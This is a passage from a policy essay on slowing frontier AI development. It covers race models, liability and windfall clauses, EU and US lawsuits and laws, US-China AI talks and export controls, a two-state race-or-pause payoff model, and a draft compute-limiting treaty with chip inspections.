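If *D* doubles to 200, the figure for a race stays at 12.5, while the second and third figures rise to 62.5 and 112.5. The suicide region therefore grows as the technology becomes more dangerous.

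Liability makes the leader cautious again because only the leader pays it, so it doesn't cancel out. A liability of *D* would raise the threshold to 37.5, where the leader again counts its own expected loss. A second *D* makes it count its rival's loss too, which is why Tan arrives at 2*D*. By the same algebra, five players would require 5*D*, and a liability that also covered the rest of the world would have to be far larger.

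The result depends on what a player expects its rival to do if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI, so waiting prevents nothing. If the rival might wait too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger potential disaster can make both players more careful. Tan's model fits the last days of a race that nobody expects to stop better than it fits a developer deciding whether to spend another month on tests.

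Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. If a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, taking the lead seems to that player like a way to reduce the danger. With the figures above, this belief lowers the player's threshold from 12.5 to zero. Both players can believe their own AI is the safer one, and a larger *D* then gives both a stronger reason to hurry.

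Sharing the prize also encourages delay by reducing what a developer loses by coming second. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute part of the profits from very powerful AI. In the example, giving the follower a 40% share delays deployment as much as a liability of 200 does, and with equal shares neither player gains by going first.

But the money must go to the rival. If the leader gave 40% to the public instead, the follower would still get nothing, and the threshold would rise only to about 20.8. A clause that benefits everyone may be fairer, but it does much less to slow the race. Rivals who agreed to share profits could also face an antitrust lawsuit.

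### Could any legal system demand so much?

Tan admits that nobody could post 2*D* as security if *D* is the cost of global ruin. Even at $1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, about 6,500 times what Anthropic was worth at the end of November 2026. Courts could not collect that much before a catastrophe and would not exist after one.

Tan therefore wants developers to deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula for 2*D* doesn't quite fit this plan, because it assumes that the developer pays only if the AI is misaligned. If the loss of the deposit is certain, the deposit only needs to equal the expected harm, which is 40 in the example instead of 200. For a 1% chance of killing everyone, the deposit would still be $80 trillion.

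A much smaller deposit could still be useful, since losing $50 billion would far outweigh the $570 million that a month's lead was worth to Anthropic in the earlier calculation. Tan acknowledges that such a deposit would not deter a developer that expected to dominate the world by deploying first. The deposit would also work only as well as the certificate, so someone would have to decide whether the model was safe, as a regulator would under Amodei's proposal.

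Governments have often limited liability for new technologies instead of increasing it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* lists Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media as American examples, and warns that lawsuits could halt software innovation. American nuclear law is a compromise. Plant owners must buy insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a common fund, but the law caps their total liability.

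### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. As The Legal 500 explains in *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it treats software as a product even if customers use it over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. The new rules should help them in several ways:

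- A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The developer can't escape by saying that the defect appeared later if an update caused it.
- A hacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes.
- Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, and the law no longer allows financial caps, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

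A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. If courts apply this presumption to the EU AI Act's duties, a developer that ignores those duties could face victims' claims as well as a fine.

But only people can claim under the directive, not companies, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after the attack. It is less clear whether the directive covers a model that a developer uses only internally. Such a model is never on the market, but the directive also applies to products that a company has "put into service". The directive provides only compensation, so a European version of Weil's punitive damages would need another law.

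A model released before 9 December stays under the old rules. This gave developers only a small reason to hurry, because a substantial update can bring a model under the new rules, as Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out. By June, only Hungary had passed the necessary national law. Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

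The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI caused harm. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 while reconsidering EU regulation more broadly, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Companies harmed by someone else's AI must therefore rely on national law.

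### American lawsuits and bills

The leading American cases concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Lawyers disagree about whether the judge also decided that the chatbot was a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated it as one because the claims were about its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The case settled before trial, without a final ruling on the question.

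In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused his death and blames his misuse of it, including breaches of its terms of service. A California court has combined the case with 11 others. In these cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which could defeat the product liability claims.

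KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) shows that families were still arguing in court on 1 December, more than 15 months after the Raines sued. OpenAI had released several generations of models by then, which supports Fathom's objection about delay.

Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that, in one of the combined cases, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, who killed her. If the estate won, developers would have more reason to consider harm to people who never used their products.

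States are suing as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, but they also cite the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. That claim may matter more for frontier AI than the others, because it concerns what a developer does before release.

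Oregon sued OpenAI in November for at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). That is about 19 days of OpenAI's third-quarter sales. If all ten states won the same amount, the total would be about half a year's sales, a much greater threat than the maximum fines in the state AI laws.

American lawmakers have proposed both widening and narrowing AI developers' liability. As introduced in 2025, the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their AI, provided they published information about their models. California has already widened liability a little. Since January 2026, a defendant there can't escape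 responsibility by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

### Have lawsuits or insurers delayed a model?

Lawsuits have changed products. Thubron attributes several changes to the Raine case, including a rule that ChatGPT may not discuss suicide with users under 18. OpenAI relaxed some of its mental health restrictions a month later. It kept selling ChatGPT while it made these changes, so they are weak evidence that a lawsuit could make it postpone a model.

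Oregon alleges that OpenAI responded to reports of danger by launching a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave lawsuits as the reason for any of their 2026 delays, although fear of liability may have been part of their concern about security.

A court could order a delay directly. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a judge agreed, OpenAI could not pay damages and keep offering children the same access.

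Insurers have shown more caution about AI than many developers. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion could make a wealthy company more careful, because it would have to pay for its own accidents, but the victims of a company that can't pay would get nothing. There is no public sign that an exclusion has delayed a frontier model, and one probably wouldn't while developers can lawfully release models without insurance.

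### Liability alongside regulation

Researchers disagree about whether AI governance should rely mainly on liability or on regulation. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, gives tort law an important but secondary role, mostly to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

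Weil's argument is persuasive for accidents that a developer or its insurer could pay for, because the developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. It is much weaker for the largest disasters, where his solution requires judges to estimate very small probabilities and insurers to cover enormous sums. A regulator also has to estimate the danger, but it can stop a release even if no one could pay for the damage.

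Amodei wants both regulation and tort liability. In a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that regulation "should not be a substitute for, and should not weaken, existing tort liability", and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. He also argues that liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Amodei doesn't go as far as Weil, however. He would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is a negligence standard. Anthropic would therefore owe nothing for a disaster that happened despite reasonable precautions, though it would have to pay under strict liability. Developers would still be more exposed than under a law that protected them in return for compliance, because a company could follow every rule and still have to convince a jury that reasonable care did not require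 it to wait.

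## Will governments accept delay in their own race?

A government can use liability, fines or a waiting period to make its developers wait, but its country then gives up some growth and investment, and perhaps some military advantage over countries whose developers carry on. The United States and China, home to most frontier AI development, face the same problem as competing developers, because each may prefer that both slow down but neither wants to do so alone.

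A government can make competing companies obey the same rule, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. A joint delay therefore depends on what each country wants and what it can check about the other.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

For most of 2026, President Trump opposed slowing AI down. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he had been adamant that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead. He also wanted investment in data centres. In November, after voters from both parties had shown they opposed unlimited construction of the centres, he urged communities to accept them and announced penalties for companies that tried to build them abroad.

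China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in late September. The two governments had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, neither of which mentioned slowing down. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council, its cabinet, promised it "in November 2026". The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the State Council called it AI. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

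The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The United States has taken only part of the first step, because the state laws that require such reports define incidents narrowly and send the reports to state officials. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

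In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Public reports up to early December do not describe a separate November round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and two announcements about AI followed.

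Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Nine days after the two leaders met, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

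The Chinese account of the meeting is similar in tone. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China has endorsed talks and human control, but these statements do not commit it to a slower pace.

Both countries can keep the military pledge while developing AI as fast as they like. More surprisingly, Trump explained the guardrails by saying that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". But on the same day, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The administration had begun to talk about a shared danger but still relied on the American lead for protection.

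### How much delay can a lead pay for?

If American developers pause while Chinese developers continue at the same pace, the American lead shrinks by a month for each month of the pause. Estimates of that lead measure different things.

Amodei's estimate that American and Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months apart is an executive's judgement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and their figure is a year older than Amodei's. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Its models can still be only months behind, because Chinese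 developers can import some chips, rent others abroad and use the ones they have more efficiently.

These figures don't show how long the United States could safely wait. Comparisons of released models leave out models that companies use only internally, so the real gap may be larger or smaller. Catching up may also be easier than leading, so a Chinese developer might slow down after reaching the American frontier. In that case, a pause that used up the whole American lead would produce a tie, at least for a while.

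Lifland estimated that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If the United States adopted the rule alone and China kept its pace, the delay would use up 58% to 83% of a six-month US lead, or 29% to 42% of a twelve-month lead. The United States would probably stay ahead, but it could not expect to if it stopped development for two years.

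A pause agreed only between the United States and China could also last only a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that another country would probably catch up with the two countries in a couple of years, so a longer pause would have to include nearly every country.

### Do export controls buy time?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to make its lead last longer. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept their pace, a six-month American pause would let them catch up. If chip shortages halved their pace, the same pause would shorten the lead by only three months, and American developers could pause for a year before China caught up.

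By November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further. The new restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power to train models without owning the chips.

The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry. Trump wanted to sell China only older chips. But he acknowledged that if the US sold it none, "they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ.

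A separate Chinese chip industry would weaken export controls and could make a later agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can hope to track AI chips mainly because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. Export controls gain time now, but if they push China to build its own chip industry, they could make a longer, jointly verified delay harder to achieve.

The American restrictions may also make China less willing to negotiate. The Commerce Department announced the new ones three days before Trump met Xi, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed them among the strains on the two countries' truce. China could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down together was meant to preserve the American lead. McGuire told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A government that expects to catch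 up next year may prefer to wait until then to negotiate.

But the United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits it can verify. China would then get chips for permitted uses sooner than it could make them itself.

### When would both states choose to pause?

Opponents of a pause argue that each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with investments of over $53 billion.

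*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with a model of two states. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But readers can check the mathematics themselves.

Each state chooses to race or to pause. Racing makes it faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has no such risk if it wins. Four variables determine which choice is better:

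- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W* is the advantage of winning. At *W* = 1 the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and at *W* = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of the AI, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1. Both states suffer this cost, whoever built the AI.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, a small advantage nearly decides the race.

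A state's expected payoff is

**P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*],**

where *s* is its own level of safety and *t* is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses does as well as if its capability had risen by 0.15.

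Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is about 82%. The formula then gives these payoffs:

| A state's choice and its rival's | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
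| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, a state considers losing control only as bad as a safe win is good. It does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would be better off if both paused. At *C* = 10, a state does better by pausing, even if its rival races. At *C* = 5, each state does best by copying the other, so they may both pause or both race.

With these figures, racing is always better when *C* is below about 1.6, and pausing is always better when it is above about 8.9. Between those values, the better choice depends on whether a government trusts its rival to wait too. Such a government needs good evidence that its rival is waiting, but does not need to be forced to wait itself. Inspections are therefore most useful to governments that are already quite worried.

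The range changes with the other variables. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, its limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would win.

The result changes more when one state has a lead, which is closer to the US-China race. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. At *C* = 2, the leader does better by pausing even if the follower races, with a payoff of 0.51 instead of 0.45. But the follower still prefers to race and would agree to pause only if *C* were above about 3.6. In the model, a leader that pauses alone reduces the chance of disaster from 15% to about 6% but raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

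### What the model leaves out

In this model, pausing does not reduce growth. One of the two states still builds superintelligence, and the prize is worth as much as it would be without a pause. If each state lost 0.1 in growth and investment by pausing, the limits for two equal rivals would rise from about 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.4 and 12.5. Governments that count these losses would pause only if they feared a disaster considerably more.

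The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, that both governments agree on *C*, and that each state acts as a single person would. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A president who delays AI suffers the political damage now, while much of the benefit may come under a successor.

They argue that the perceived value of *C* is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and a 2023 declaration in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This shows that more people are worried, but it is weak evidence of how much of a lead their leaders would give up. Trump's remark that AI "may be too super" is more relevant because he could order a delay. But he gave up nothing by making it, and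 his administration had just tightened its chip controls to stay ahead.

### Is a domestic slowdown enough?

Amodei believes developers can make the risks of AI very small without a pause. In September, he proposed that democracies control the pace of AI and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in his November essay, so Lifland takes the essay to imply that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though he notes that Amodei never says so explicitly. Lifland himself thinks the safety work would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

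The two men disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If the United States is twelve months ahead and export controls halve China's pace, American developers could wait about two years before China caught up. With a six-month lead, they could wait one year. Even on these favourable assumptions, a purely domestic slowdown is enough only if one or two more years can make AI safe.

Nobody knows whether they can. The tests of OpenAI's Astra showed that developers still have trouble finding out whether a model is safe, let alone making it safe. That seems a good reason to prepare for a longer delay than the lead allows, although Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

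Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. In the model, this signal could help if each state wants to do what the other does, but not if China prefers to race whatever the United States does.

Time is the main problem with this plan. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. At China's present pace, a six- or twelve-month lead would disappear long before such talks ended, and China could gain by prolonging them. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit that loss, though it would be a weaker signal.

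### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have written a complete draft of an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it, and most other countries would join. It divides training runs by the number of computing operations they take:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing at the site, and it may use only approved methods |
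| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The ban would begin at a hundredth of the size at which California's law starts to cover a model. It would rule out even repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3, an older Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Developers could still train an existing model further, using at most 10^23 operations.

Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for areas such as medicine or self-driving cars. Countries would keep the benefits they already get from AI but give up those of more capable general models, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

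Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that inspectors could visit. It would have to update a register of these chips every 90 days and get approval before moving any. Someone who secretly used 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and almost two years to perform 10^24.

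Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so limiting a data centre to slow cables could prevent large training runs while letting it serve customers. Scher and colleagues still expect inspectors to need continuous access at first, because owners could probably evade remote monitoring.

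A limit on computing power would become less effective as researchers found better training methods. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans or restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers (the leading companies employ roughly 5,000), and governments would offer asylum to people who exposed secret projects. Any country that values free research would find the research restrictions hard to accept, and Scher and colleagues themselves call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

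A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain. The treaty's Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the country to surrender chips. As a last resort, members could act to disrupt the project themselves.

The enforcement rules are weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They would at first be the council's only members, and it would decide by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies on their intelligence services to make up for this, and each would receive all the information that the treaty's inspectors collected. But if either country caught the other cheating, it would have to respond with its own sanctions or threats.

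The draft also relies on a technical assumption that may be out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on preventing new training because they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed. A treaty written now would probably also have to control what finished models do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder to verify.

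The treaty's proposers acknowledge that the political will for it did not exist in 2025, and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. The US-China incident channel could be one of the first steps. Exchanging testing methods would be more useful, because two governments that trust the same tests are more likely to agree about the danger.

### What arms inspections achieved

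The START treaty shows that hostile governments can verify large sacrifices. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, and each side had to phase out more than 4,000.

Each side could check that the other was complying. They exchanged the locations and site diagrams of their weapons, shared almost all the flight data from missile tests and agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The governments had once counted much of this information among their most valuable secrets, so secrecy alone does not make an AI agreement impossible.

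But each side could still destroy the other after the cuts, so neither gave up its basic protection. A country that stopped short of superintelligence would forgo a capability it might consider decisive. Missiles are also large and easy to count, whereas an AI model is a file that someone can copy, and the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work.

North Korea shows how little inspectors can do if other governments don't act on what they find. Intelligence from other countries led the International Atomic Energy Agency to demand a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production there. North Korea later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Governments might have even less time to respond to a violation of an AI treaty. The draft would let countries keep their data centres, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training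 run almost immediately.
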